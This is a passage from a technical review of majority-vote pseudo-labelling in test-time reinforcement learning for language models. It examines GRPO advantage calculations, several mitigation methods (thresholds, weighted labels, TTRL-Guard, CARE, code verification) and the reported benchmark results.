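A weak vote might seem unlikely to do much harm, since few rollouts earn the reward. But Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO's normalization makes each of those rollouts count for more. If a fraction f of the group earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Each rewarded rollout therefore has the advantage

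(1 − f) / √(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f)/f)

Multiplying this by f gives the total positive push, √(f(1 − f)), measured per rollout in the group.

| Share of rollouts rewarded | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each other rollout | Total positive push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.00 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| 30% | +1.53 | −0.65 | 0.46 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |

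The total push on the model is greatest when half the rollouts agree, but the update reinforces each rollout that gave the winning answer more strongly when fewer agree. In a group of 32, an answer that wins with 10% of the vote comes from about three solutions, and the update strongly reinforces whatever they have in common, including their mistakes.

The division by the standard deviation is only partly responsible. Without it, rollouts behind a 10% answer and a 90% answer would have advantages of 0.9 and 0.1, the same nine-to-one ratio as the 3 and 0.33 they have with the division. The division strengthens both extremes equally relative to an even split, raising the total push of a 10% or 90% vote from 36% to 60% of the push of a 50% vote.

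The table also suggests that a winning wrong answer is more harmful to the correct answer when it has a larger share of the votes. A correct rollout's advantage is −0.33 when the winning wrong answer has 10% of the votes and −3 when it has 90%.

### Abstaining and rejecting rare answers

The most direct fix is to give no positive reward when the vote is weak. Yan and colleagues accept the majority answer only if it appears in at least 37.5% of the rollouts and leads the next most common answer by more than 12.5 percentage points.

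They also use negative pseudo-labels, which mark some answers as wrong. An answer gets a negative label if fewer than 12.5% of the rollouts reach it and those rollouts have at least the average entropy for that problem. The entropy condition is meant to protect rare correct answers that the model reached with confidence. An accepted answer earns a reward equal to its vote share, a rejected answer earns its share minus 0.125, and a small extra term favours answers with low entropy.

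Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the test questions, as Zuo and colleagues had done, and removed one component at a time. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| Ordinary majority voting | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| Full method | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| Without abstaining | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| Without negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| Without the entropy condition | 3.6 | 39.3 |

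Abstaining without negative labels did slightly worse than ordinary majority voting on both sets. On AMC, abstaining made almost no difference even in the full method. It seems to have helped only on AIME and only with negative labels. The AIME gain from 2.6% to 8.4% is about 28 more correct answers out of 480, with 16 answers to each of 30 questions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved more. With 32 rollouts per problem, it scored 26.9% on AIME 2025 using Yan and colleagues' method and 16.8% using ordinary majority voting. With 64 rollouts, the scores were 22.8% and 19.0%. Yan and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as larger votes become more reliable, but most of the change came from a fall in their method's score, which could be due to chance. With 32 rollouts, the average gain over five test sets was 7.7 points. Most of that came from Minerva, a set of physics-based problems on which ordinary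 majority voting broke down during training. The average gain on the other four sets was 2.8 points.

On the same set, Qwen2.5-3B did worse with the new method, at 29.5% against 31.6%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the small model's knowledge and to answers that differ only in rounding or form, which split the votes for the correct answer. The thresholds then leave the model with little positive reward.

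The negative labels were almost always accurate during training on AMC, but high accuracy was easier to reach because 77% of the untrained model's answers were wrong, and rare answers are more likely to be wrong than common ones. On AIME 2024, correct solutions had an average entropy of 0.208 and incorrect ones 0.288. This is weak support for the entropy condition, which compares answers to the same problem, because the averages pool all the problems and correct solutions come mostly from the easier ones. The drop from 8.4% to 3.6% when Yan and colleagues removed the condition is better evidence that it helps.

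Negative labels can also lead to a wrong pseudo-label later. Suppose a wrong answer has 30% of the samples, the correct answer has 20%, and the other 50% are scattered among rare wrong answers that all receive negative labels. The leading wrong answer is below the threshold, so no answer gets a positive label. But GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so penalizing the rare answers gives the two most common answers a positive advantage of nearly the same size. Both then grow, and their ratio stays at about three to two. Once the rare answers fall below 37.5% of the samples, the leading wrong answer passes both thresholds and becomes the pseudo-label. The same process would have helped the correct answer if it had started ahead, because penalizing rare answers makes the vote more decisive without changing which answer leads, unless training on other problems changes the order in the meantime.

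### Spreading the reward and penalizing scattered groups

Yu and colleagues treat every distinct answer as a possible label, rather than choosing between one label and none. For each answer, they compute the GRPO update as if it were correct, then take a weighted average of these updates. The weights come from a bell-shaped curve centred on a vote share of 100%, so more common answers get more weight.

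The eight rollouts from the first example show the effect. The correct answer, 15, lost to 12 by three votes to two. With the curve's usual formula and the paper's settings, 12 gets a weight of 32%, 15 gets 23%, and the other three answers get 15% each. The advantages below include GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage, majority answer only | Advantage, all answers weighted |
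|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | +1.29 | +0.11 |
| 15 (true) | 2 | −0.77 | −0.03 |
| 7, 9, 20 | 1 each | −0.77 | −0.09 |

Weighting by vote share preserves the order of the vote, and the wrong answer still receives the only positive push. But that push is less than a tenth as strong, and the update hardly penalizes the correct rollouts.

Yu and colleagues add two more rules. If no answer has at least three of the 16 votes, they assume that all the rollouts are wrong, set every reward to zero and subtract 1 from every advantage. The update then makes all the rollouts less likely. They also give each problem a fixed weight based on the size of its majority in the untrained model, so problems with weak initial votes have less influence.

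They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six test sets, four in mathematics and two in science.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 |
| Ordinary majority voting | 42.2 |
| Full method | 51.0 |
| Majority answer only, other rules kept | 37.5 |
| No penalty for scattered groups | 42.1 |
| Scattered groups ignored instead of penalized | 41.7 |
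| No problem weights | 47.7 |
| Gold training | 51.4 |

Here too, ignoring the scattered groups gave nearly the same result as training on them normally. Penalizing them raised the average by about nine points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalty steers the model away from unreliable lines of reasoning and towards alternatives, but they did not test this explanation separately.

The new method's near match with gold training depends on the science tests, where it scored higher. On the four mathematics sets, it averaged 46.1%, against 40.0% for ordinary majority voting and 49.0% for gold training, so it closed about two thirds of the gap between them. It also remained stable for about 1,600 steps, whereas ordinary majority voting began to collapse after 50.

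The method is very sensitive to its settings. Requiring two votes instead of three lowered the average to 42.5%, requiring five lowered it to 43.0%, and doubling the penalty lowered it to 39.1%. Every neighbouring value that Yu and colleagues tried for the threshold, the penalty or the width of the curve lowered the average by at least seven points. Because the method worked well at only one of the settings tried, it is likely to need retuning elsewhere.

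The same settings also beat ordinary majority voting on other models, which counts against that concern. In a fuller 2026 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.6% across five mathematics sets with their method and 40.5% with ordinary majority voting. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 20.6% and 19.3%. They also report that the accuracy of OctoThinker's majority answers on AIME 2024 fell from 10.0% to 6.7% under ordinary majority voting and rose from 10.0% to 16.7% under their method. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the fall is one question and the rise is two.

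A comparison with the thresholds of Yan and colleagues is inconclusive. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yan and colleagues' method scored higher than Yu and colleagues' on AIME 2024 (21.9% against 16.7%) but lower on AMC (36.1% against 40.0%). The scores were also measured differently, since Yu and colleagues used greedy decoding for these results and Yan and colleagues averaged sampled answers.

### Weighting by sampling reliability

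Wang and colleagues address only finite-rollout variation, because they think it is generally impossible to detect that a model's most likely answer is wrong without outside information. They use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of solutions and makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The winner gives the chosen answer and the loser gives a different one.

Each problem contributes eight pairs. When the vote is weak, the method puts more of the problem's weight on pairs where the model already favors the winner over the loser more strongly than a reference model does, and these pairs produce smaller updates. Wang and colleagues prove that a weaker vote therefore lowers an upper limit on the size of the problem's update.

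The protection may be slight in practice. The reference model is the model from the end of the previous step, so the current and reference models are identical at the start of each step. At that point, no winner has become more likely relative to its loser, so all eight pairs have equal weight, regardless of the strength of the vote. Vote strength can matter only after other updates in the same step have changed the model.

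With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, making the weighting depend on the vote raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC, a gain of about three problems, and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH-500. Another component chooses the pseudo-label by how much the probability of each answer's solutions rose in the last update, instead of by counting votes. It added 1.2 points on AMC and 1.9 on MATH-500. This rule could make an error harder to correct, because an answer that gained probability in the last update is more likely to be chosen next.

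Across five models and six test sets, the full method matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 cases, including two in which every method collapsed. On AIME 2025, where every model had its lowest initial score, it never beat the best earlier method. It tied once, lost twice and collapsed along with the others twice. That is consistent with its aim, because the most-voted answer is probably wrong most often on the hardest problems.

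### A confident wrong majority

Suppose that 90% of the rollouts on a problem give the same wrong answer and 10% give the correct one. The wrong answer easily passes both of Yan and colleagues' thresholds. The correct answer is rare enough to receive a negative label if its solutions have high entropy. Even if it avoids that label, the result is the same as in ordinary majority voting, because the group has only two reward values. Once GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, only which answer has the higher reward matters.

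| Method | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Advantage of each correct rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority voting | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| Thresholds and negative labels (Yan and colleagues) | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| All answers weighted (Yu and colleagues) | +0.22 | −1.99 |

Weighting all the answers removes only a third of the push towards the wrong answer, compared with more than nine tenths in the weak-vote example. The penalty for scattered groups doesn't apply, and if the untrained model was equally confident, the problem's fixed weight is 0.98 out of 1. Wang and colleagues' reliability weighting also treats a 90% vote as almost fully reliable.

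Adjusting the thresholds would not solve this. If two problems have the same vote counts, and the majority is right on one and wrong on the other, any rule based on the counts must treat them alike. A rule strict enough to reject wrong answers with strong majorities would also reject correct answers with equally strong majorities, and strong majorities supply most of the correct labels. Entropy adds some information, but a model can also reach a wrong answer with low entropy.

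A further safeguard used by Wang and colleagues could make such an error permanent. The first time all the rollouts for a problem agree, the method stores them. If a later vote favours a different answer, the method trains the model to reproduce the stored solutions. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, presumably because most of the unanimous answers were right. But when the stored answer is wrong and the later vote is right, the method trains the model back towards the wrong answer.

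Training can also turn a weak majority for a wrong answer into a strong one. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet the majority answer's share of the rollouts rose towards 100%. Accuracy, only 0.8% at the start, fell to zero. The low initial agreement was a useful sign that the majority answer might be wrong, but it disappeared as the model trained on its own errors.

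Vote share is therefore most informative before training begins. Yu and colleagues found that problem weights fixed from the untrained model's votes kept training stable, while weights recalculated from current votes led to collapse at around 100 steps. But fixed weights can't help when the untrained model is already confident and wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* proposes estimating rewards from an ensemble of models instead of one, which could expose such an error if the models don't all make the same mistake.

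## Following each problem through a training run

Most of the gains described so far, including those that Zuo and colleagues reported for test-time training, are averages over a benchmark. An average can rise while the model's answers to many problems go from right to wrong. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every problem through majority-vote training to find out how often this happens. They call the accuracy gains "largely an illusion of learning" because, by their count, the model lost the ability to solve far more problems than it learned to solve. Most of these losses come from one run, and they are hard to reconcile with the test scores reported for that run.

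They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on the questions in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. Like Zuo and colleagues, they used 64 rollouts per question for the vote and 32 for the update. They made 60 passes through each AIME set and 30 through AMC and MATH-500.

### Six outcomes for a problem

Lin and colleagues measure a problem's accuracy as the share of its rollouts that give the true answer, which requires gold labels. They average this accuracy over the first three checkpoints (recorded points in training) and over the last five, then sort problems by comparing the two averages.

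| Outcome | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Always Right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points below initial |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Marginal Degraded | From 15% to below 70% | More than 15 points below initial |
| Marginal Stable | From 15% to below 70% | At most 15 points below initial |
| Always Wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

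The paper describes these classes as mutually exclusive, but their conditions overlap. A problem that falls from 90% to 65% meets the conditions for both Stable Always Right and Degraded, and one that falls from 60% to 30% is both Degraded and Marginal Degraded. A fall from 75% to 57% fits no class. The paper gives no rule for such cases.

It is also easier for a problem to qualify as Degraded than as Learned. A problem that falls from 55% to 34% is Degraded, but one that rises from 34% to 55% is Marginal Stable, as is one that rises from 20% to 95%. To count as Learned, a problem must start below 15% and gain more than 35 points. The ratio of Degraded to Learned problems therefore overstates how much more often training hurts performance on a problem than improves it.

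### One run supplies most of the damage

Across the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5% of problems were Stable Always Right, 21.6% were Degraded and 0.7% were Learned. Each of the three models had 530 problems, so these percentages correspond to about 343 Degraded problems and 11 Learned ones in total, a ratio of 31 to 1 that Lin and colleagues emphasize.

The results on MATH-500 differ enormously between models. All figures in the table are percentages.

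| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Always Right | 2.8 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Degraded | 53.8 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| Learned | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| pass@1 before → after | 43.9 → 52.1 | 77.2 → 81.0 | 52.9 → 89.1 |

Llama's run on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of the 343 Degraded problems. Without it, the Degraded share would be about 7% and the ratio about seven to one.

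Lin and colleagues explain the spread by how difficult each benchmark was for the model. Llama could solve almost nothing on AIME 2025, so it had almost no correct answers to lose, while Qwen3-4B already solved most of MATH-500. They expect the worst damage at intermediate difficulty, where a model produces plausible wrong answers that can win the vote.

Llama's results on AMC fit this less well. AMC is harder for Llama than MATH-500, but only 12.0% of AMC problems degraded, while 24.1% stayed right. Llama could initially solve the problems in both of these classes, and on MATH-500 about 95% of them degraded. That looks more like a collapse of the whole run than many separate cases of lock-in.

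### Could pass@1 have risen at the same time?

Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues say that sharpening on problems the model could already solve hid the damage. Many small gains can hide a few large losses, but the paper's figures for each class show that the other problems didn't gain enough to do so.

Llama's Degraded problems lost 63 points of accuracy on average. They make up 53.8% of the benchmark, so they alone lower the overall average by about 34 points. Stable Always Right problems lost 4 points on average, and Always Wrong problems didn't change. Only the Learned class improved, and it contained one problem. Together, the six classes give an overall fall of about 36 points, but the reported pass@1 rises by 8. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a fall of about 9 points, but the reported pass@1 rises by 4.

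Lin and colleagues describe the Stable Always Right problems as solvable before training, but the initial accuracy seems to include early gains, which may explain part of the discrepancy. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.4% before training, yet four of the 30 problems were Stable Always Right. At 70% or more each, those four alone would have given a score of at least 9.3%. Some problems must have improved before or during the first three checkpoints, but they are counted as right from the start. This makes the Learned share too low, and it may also explain how Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500 with only two Learned problems.

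Early gains can't explain Llama's final accuracy, however. Even if every class began as high as its definition and average change allow, Llama's final accuracy over the 500 problems would be at most about 31%, not the reported 52.1%. Both figures could be correct if 52.1% is the best score during the run and the classes describe its end, but the paper doesn't say so, and it describes Llama's pass@1 as stable or slightly improving. Its appendix also uses the term "pseudo-label accuracy", which could mean how often the majority vote was right rather than what share of rollouts were right. That reading would explain little of the gap, because the two measures are nearly equal once the rollouts agree. The 53.8% is therefore best treated as provisional.

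### Gold training also loses solved problems

Even accurate counts of damage would need to be compared with counts from training on gold labels, which Lin and colleagues did not run. Models can lose solved problems under gold labels too. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on problems with images and later rechecked problems it had once answered correctly in every rollout. In 269 of 1,275 checks (21%), at least one rollout was wrong. This is a milder kind of loss than degradation, since a single wrong rollout is enough to count.

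*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of checkpoints from gold training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The share of validation problems that the earlier checkpoint could solve but the later one couldn't was often above 10% and reached 35%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that by step 300 of gold training, newly solved questions no longer made up for lost ones on five of six benchmarks, even with 256 attempts per question. Some of the degradation under majority voting would probably also have happened with gold labels, but these studies measure loss too differently to estimate how much.

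Gold training also rarely produces what Lin and colleagues call learning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 answers to each problem before and after gold training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On training problems the model had solved at most four times in 256, accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point. The large gains came on problems it already solved fairly often. Of 78 MATH-500 problems that started with accuracy between 25% and 50%, 83.3% rose above 50% and one fell into a lower band. In Lin and colleagues' scheme, the problems that rose would count as Marginal Stable.

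A Learned share near zero is therefore weak evidence that majority voting in particular fails to teach. Going from 30% to 90% on a problem is a gain in reliability, whether or not the model could already reach the answer. Kim and colleagues found that only one of 78 middling problems got worse, which does suggest that gold labels protect such problems well. It also makes it more likely that wrong votes caused Llama's losses, if they are real. A run with gold labels, using the same Llama model on MATH-500, would have tested this directly.

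### The extinction window

For problems that ended as Degraded or Always Wrong, Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the correct answer won the vote, which they call the correct-vote rate. For Llama on MATH-500, this rate started near 58% and fell almost to zero by the last third of training. They call the early period in which the correct answer can still win the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME.

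Much of this decline results from choosing problems by how they ended. Degraded problems must start with at least half of their rollouts correct, so the correct answer wins nearly all of their early votes. It seldom wins early votes on Always Wrong problems, which start below 15%. For Llama, Degraded problems account for about 60% of the two classes combined (53.8 of 90.2 percentage points). The definitions alone therefore imply a starting rate close to 58%, and they also guarantee that the Degraded problems get worse.

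The definition of Degraded doesn't determine how far the rate fell. A problem that drops from 95% to 70% correct could count as Degraded even if the correct answer still wins every vote, so a rate near zero means that the correct answer lost its lead on almost every problem in the group. This fits the lock-in that He and colleagues saw when they trained on 32 problems with wrong majorities.

According to Lin and colleagues, a wrong answer becomes locked in once more than half of the rollouts give it. They report that problems which enter the Degraded class "rarely recover to Stable AR status", but give no count. Stable AR (Always Right) also requires an initial accuracy of 70%, so a problem that began at 60%, fell and fully recovered could never qualify. Wilson and Huang's results on unseen problems suggest that training on other problems can still overturn a wrong answer that more than half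 of the rollouts give.

The window may be very short for many problems. Lin and colleagues pooled the three models on three benchmarks and found that, early in training, the wrong answer had less than half of the rollouts on only about 30% of Degraded problems. By definition, Degraded problems averaged at least 50% correct over the first three checkpoints, so no wrong answer could have held a majority on average during that period. Both figures can be true only if most of the reversals came soon after the third checkpoint. An intervention would then have to act within the first few passes.

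### Flip rate as a warning

An observer without gold labels can't see the correct-vote rate, but can see whether the majority answer keeps changing. Lin and colleagues define the flip rate of a batch as the share of problems whose majority answer differs from the one at the previous step. For a single problem, it is the share of the last five votes that changed the answer:

flip rate = changes of the majority answer in the last five votes / 5

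With eight problems per step, a MATH-500 problem comes up about every 62 steps, so its "previous step" is presumably the previous pass through the dataset. Collecting five votes would then take five passes, a sixth of a 30-pass run, and about half of the extinction window would have passed by the time a problem has a full history.

In Llama's run on AMC, the flip rate rose sharply at first, while the correct answer still won the vote on more than 31% of problems. The flip rate then collapsed as the votes settled on wrong answers, and pass@1 fell afterwards. On MATH-500, the flip rate rose more gradually before it subsided. The models' pass@1 curves stayed close together while flip rates were high and separated only after flip rates had dropped. Lin and colleagues call the flip rate a leading indicator because its drop came before these changes in pass@1.

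The order alone doesn't make a useful alarm, because the flip rate also falls when a model settles on the correct answer and stops changing its vote. Lin and colleagues don't give a threshold for a whole run, a lead time in steps or a false-alarm rate. Testing the alarm would require fixing a rule in advance and counting how often it fired before a fall in accuracy, how often it fired without one, and how many falls it missed.

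Confident errors are the most likely to be missed. If a wrong answer wins every vote from the start, the flip rate stays at zero throughout, as it would on an easy problem. In Wang and colleagues' run on AIME 2025, hardly any problems had a correct majority answer that a warning could have helped preserve.

Votes also flip by chance. Wilson and Huang split 64 samples from a single trained model into two halves and compared the majority answers on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. Of the 79 problems that the vote got right in the first half, it got 10 (12.7%) wrong in the second. Of the 55 it got wrong in the first half, it got 4 (7.3%) right in the second. The vote changed between right and wrong on about a tenth of the problems with no training in between, and changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the flip rate further. Votes with more rollouts flip less, so a flip rate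 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of rollouts per vote. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of their flips resampling alone would produce.

Random changes in a problem's majority vote could trigger their per-problem rule quite often. The rule permanently marks a problem as contested once its flip rate exceeds 0.3, which with five votes means at least two changes. If a problem's vote changed by chance one time in ten, independently each time, the problem would have about a 54% probability of being marked over 30 passes.

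### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to control training in a method they call TTRL-Guard, which combines three interventions.

Flip-Rate-Aware Reward Scaling weakens the update on a problem while its vote is unstable. The basic weight is 1 − 0.5 × flip rate. The method multiplies this by 0.7 if the flip rate exceeds 0.3 and the current majority holds more than 60% of the rollouts. For example, a problem with two recent flips (a flip rate of 0.4) and a 70% majority gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Answers that have held a large majority without being contested get a weight of 0.85 for at most five updates.

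The paper's abstract says this weakens updates when the flip rate declines, but the formula does the reverse and restores full weight once the vote settles. It can therefore slow training while the majority answer is still changing, which gives the correct answer more time to become the majority, but it does nothing once the vote has settled on a wrong answer. The weight must multiply the loss, as in the paper's combined objective, because GRPO's normalization would cancel a factor applied only to the rewards.

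Minority-Preserving Sampling gives some reward to answers that lose the vote. When a problem's flip rate is above 0.3, up to 30% of its update comes from a second calculation that rewards every losing answer that appears in at least a quarter of the rollouts. The rule protects common wrong answers as well as correct ones, and it doesn't help a correct answer that appears in less than a quarter of the rollouts.

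Risk-Conditioned Sparse Updating skips a contested problem's update with 70% probability once the vote has settled, meaning that the majority answer has averaged more than half of the rollouts over the last five votes. The method has no way to detect whether that answer is correct.

The table gives pass@1 in per cent, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
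|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary majority voting | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| Reward scaling only | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| Minority preservation only | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| Skipped updates only | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| All three | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

Each intervention helped every model on average, and the combination helped most. The combined gain is only about half the sum of the separate gains, so the three seem to do much the same thing. All of them weaken or dilute the reinforcement of the current majority answer. The paper has no control that reduces every update by the same amount, which would show whether the flip rate matters.

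The largest improvement Lin and colleagues highlight is on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a relative gain of 54%. On 30 questions, that is about two and a half more correct answers. They also take the timing on AMC as causal evidence, because the method reduced the peak in flips before its accuracy became higher. But the final accuracy there was 53.8% against 52.4%, a difference of about one problem, and the interventions change the updates as well as the flip rate.

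The outcome class counts are a poor guide to accuracy here too, because they make TTRL-Guard's effect look much larger than pass@1 does. On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut Llama's Degraded share from 53.8% to 24.0% and raised its Stable Always Right share from 2.8% to 32.0%, but pass@1 rose by only 5.2 points over ordinary majority voting. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Degraded share fell from 13.8% to 3.8% while pass@1 rose by one point. SCOPE, an earlier method that weights votes by the model's confidence in each step, scored higher than TTRL-Guard with Llama on MATH-500 (61.7% against 57.3%), although Lin and colleagues say that it widened the gap between harm and benefit.

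Lin and colleagues expect TTRL-Guard to work best when the model starts with a pass@1 of about 30% to 70%. Below that range, the model gives few correct answers to protect, and above it, few problems are contested. They also warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another. Retuning them by accuracy would require gold labels, which the method is meant to avoid.

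## Removing or checking the wrong votes

TTRL-Guard slows training on contested problems, but it can't detect whether the majority answer is right, because the vote counts don't contain that information. In 2026, three groups added outside evidence: true answers, the output of computer programs, and the judgments of a separately trained model. Their experiments also test whether wrong votes cause collapse, because if they do, removing them should prevent it.

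### Training without the wrong votes

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO-17k for two passes, or about 540 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for diverging from the base model. One run of each model used gold labels and another used ordinary majority votes. In a third, they compared the majority vote with the gold label and gave the problem zero weight in the update if the vote was wrong, which they call masking.

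The majority-vote runs improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, while the masked runs stayed stable. The same happened with Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, and on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. In the majority-vote runs, label accuracy fell continually before test scores dropped sharply. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that wrong votes drive the collapse by making further wrong votes more likely.

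The order of events is weaker evidence for this than the masking, because the fall in label accuracy may be an early sign of the model's decline as well as a cause.

Masking also removes hard problems, because wrong votes are most common on them. Shafayat and colleagues had already kept training stable by using only the easiest third of DAPO. But the gold run included every hard problem and didn't collapse, so hard problems seem harmless when their labels are right. There is no comparison run on easy problems with just as many wrong votes. Masking also leaves fewer problems in each update, which could delay a collapse beyond the end of the run.

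Shafayat and colleagues' runs with stored labels suggested that wrong labels cause collapse only when they change along with the model. If a model starts answering 1 to every question, masking withholds the reward wherever the true answer isn't 1, so the habit can't spread. Masking would therefore prevent this kind of collapse even if the earlier wrong votes had done little harm.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes such a case and a remedy that leaves the wrong votes in place. Under majority voting, nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's rollouts came to end in 1, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose true answer is 1. Excluding the final-answer tokens from the update reduced this collapse without any gold labels. The vote still rewarded the reasoning behind wrong answers, but the update no longer directly reinforced the answers. This fits Wilson and Huang's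 view that wrong labels matter only to the extent that they push the model in a common direction.

### Which labels to buy

Masking requires a gold label for every problem, so it is useful only as an experiment. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore asked which labels to buy on a limited budget. They measure how much a gold label would change a problem's update by comparing the advantages it gives the rollouts with those from the vote:

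corrective advantage gap = √(sum over rollouts of (gold advantage − vote advantage)²)

In the paper's example, the correct answer is 6. Of eight rollouts, two end in 3, two in 4, one in 10 and one in 6, and two have no readable answer. The tie is broken in favor of 3, so majority voting gives each rollout that ends in 3 an advantage of +1.73 and the correct rollout −0.58. The gold label would give the correct rollout +2.65 and every other rollout −0.38. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.41.

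The same formula gives these gaps for other groups of eight:

| Rollouts | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority answer is right | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| A wrong answer wins and no rollout is correct | 2.83 |
| Five give one wrong answer and three are correct | 5.66 |

The measure favours problems where the model can produce the correct answer but a wrong answer gets more votes. In the last row, the advantages from the gold label are exactly the reverse of those from the majority vote, so the gold update would undo the majority-vote update. When no rollout is correct, a gold label only removes the reward for the wrong answer.

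Computing the gap requires the gold label, so Wang, Lu and colleagues first used the gap in an idealized test. They compared ways of choosing which problems should get gold labels, considering only problems with wrong votes. Correcting those with the largest gaps helped most. Choosing problems at random, by how scattered the answers were, or by how improbable the solutions were did not prevent collapse. Wrong votes may be most harmful when they suppress an available correct answer, or the model may learn most from gold labels on those problems. The second explanation is at least partly right, because the model still improved strongly when it trained only on the selected problems.

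Their practical method, CARE, predicts the gap before requesting a problem's label. It uses two small classifiers, whose inputs include the model's internal activations, the spread of the answers and solution lengths. The first classifier estimates whether the vote is right. CARE keeps the quarter of votes rated most reliable (a tenth for the smallest model) and reduces their influence according to the estimate. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts how many of the losing rollouts are correct, which determines the gap. CARE requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of the batch, and discards the rest. It also uses these labels to train the classifiers.

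The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six mathematics test sets. The three columns after ordinary voting all use a 20% label budget.

| Model | Before | Majority voting | Random purchases | Largest true gaps | CARE | Gold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
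| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Labels chosen at random gained almost nothing over having no labels. For the 8-billion-parameter model, CARE gained 7.1 points over majority voting with a fifth as many labels as gold training, which gained 8.1. That is about 4.4 times as much improvement per label. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about 2.8. With 40% of the labels, CARE matched gold training on the smallest model.

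CARE also beat the strategy that knew the true gaps, so better label choice can't explain all of its advantage. That strategy trained on majority votes for the 80% of problems without purchased labels, whereas CARE discarded 55% to 70% of all problems. Every other buying strategy also did better when it dropped the problems it had no purchased labels for. Much of CARE's gain therefore seems to come from ignoring doubtful votes.

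The effect was far larger on the logic puzzles. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 12.4% of them before training, 9.4% after training with majority voting, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with gold labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues say their objective is the performance of a run's best checkpoint, so scores like these may not show how well the model performed at the end of a run that collapsed.

### Checking solutions by running code

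Liao and colleagues check rollouts without gold labels. They give each problem and rollout to a verifier, usually a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, which writes a short Python program to solve the problem. An interpreter runs the program, and the rollout counts as verified if its answer matches the program's output. In the vote, verified rollouts have weight ω and all others have weight 1. The answer with the largest total weight becomes the pseudo-label.

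They mostly set ω to 5. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the wrong answer, 12, beat the correct answer, 15, by three votes to two. If one of the 15s passes the check and none of the 12s do, 15 wins six to three. If one of the 12s also passes, 12 wins seven to six.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy is in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Benchmark | Votes changed by the check | Majority voting | With code checks |
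|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.40% | 15.8 ± 2.1 | 20.8 ± 1.6 |
| AMC | 10.75% | 48.9 ± 1.6 | 50.9 ± 2.7 |
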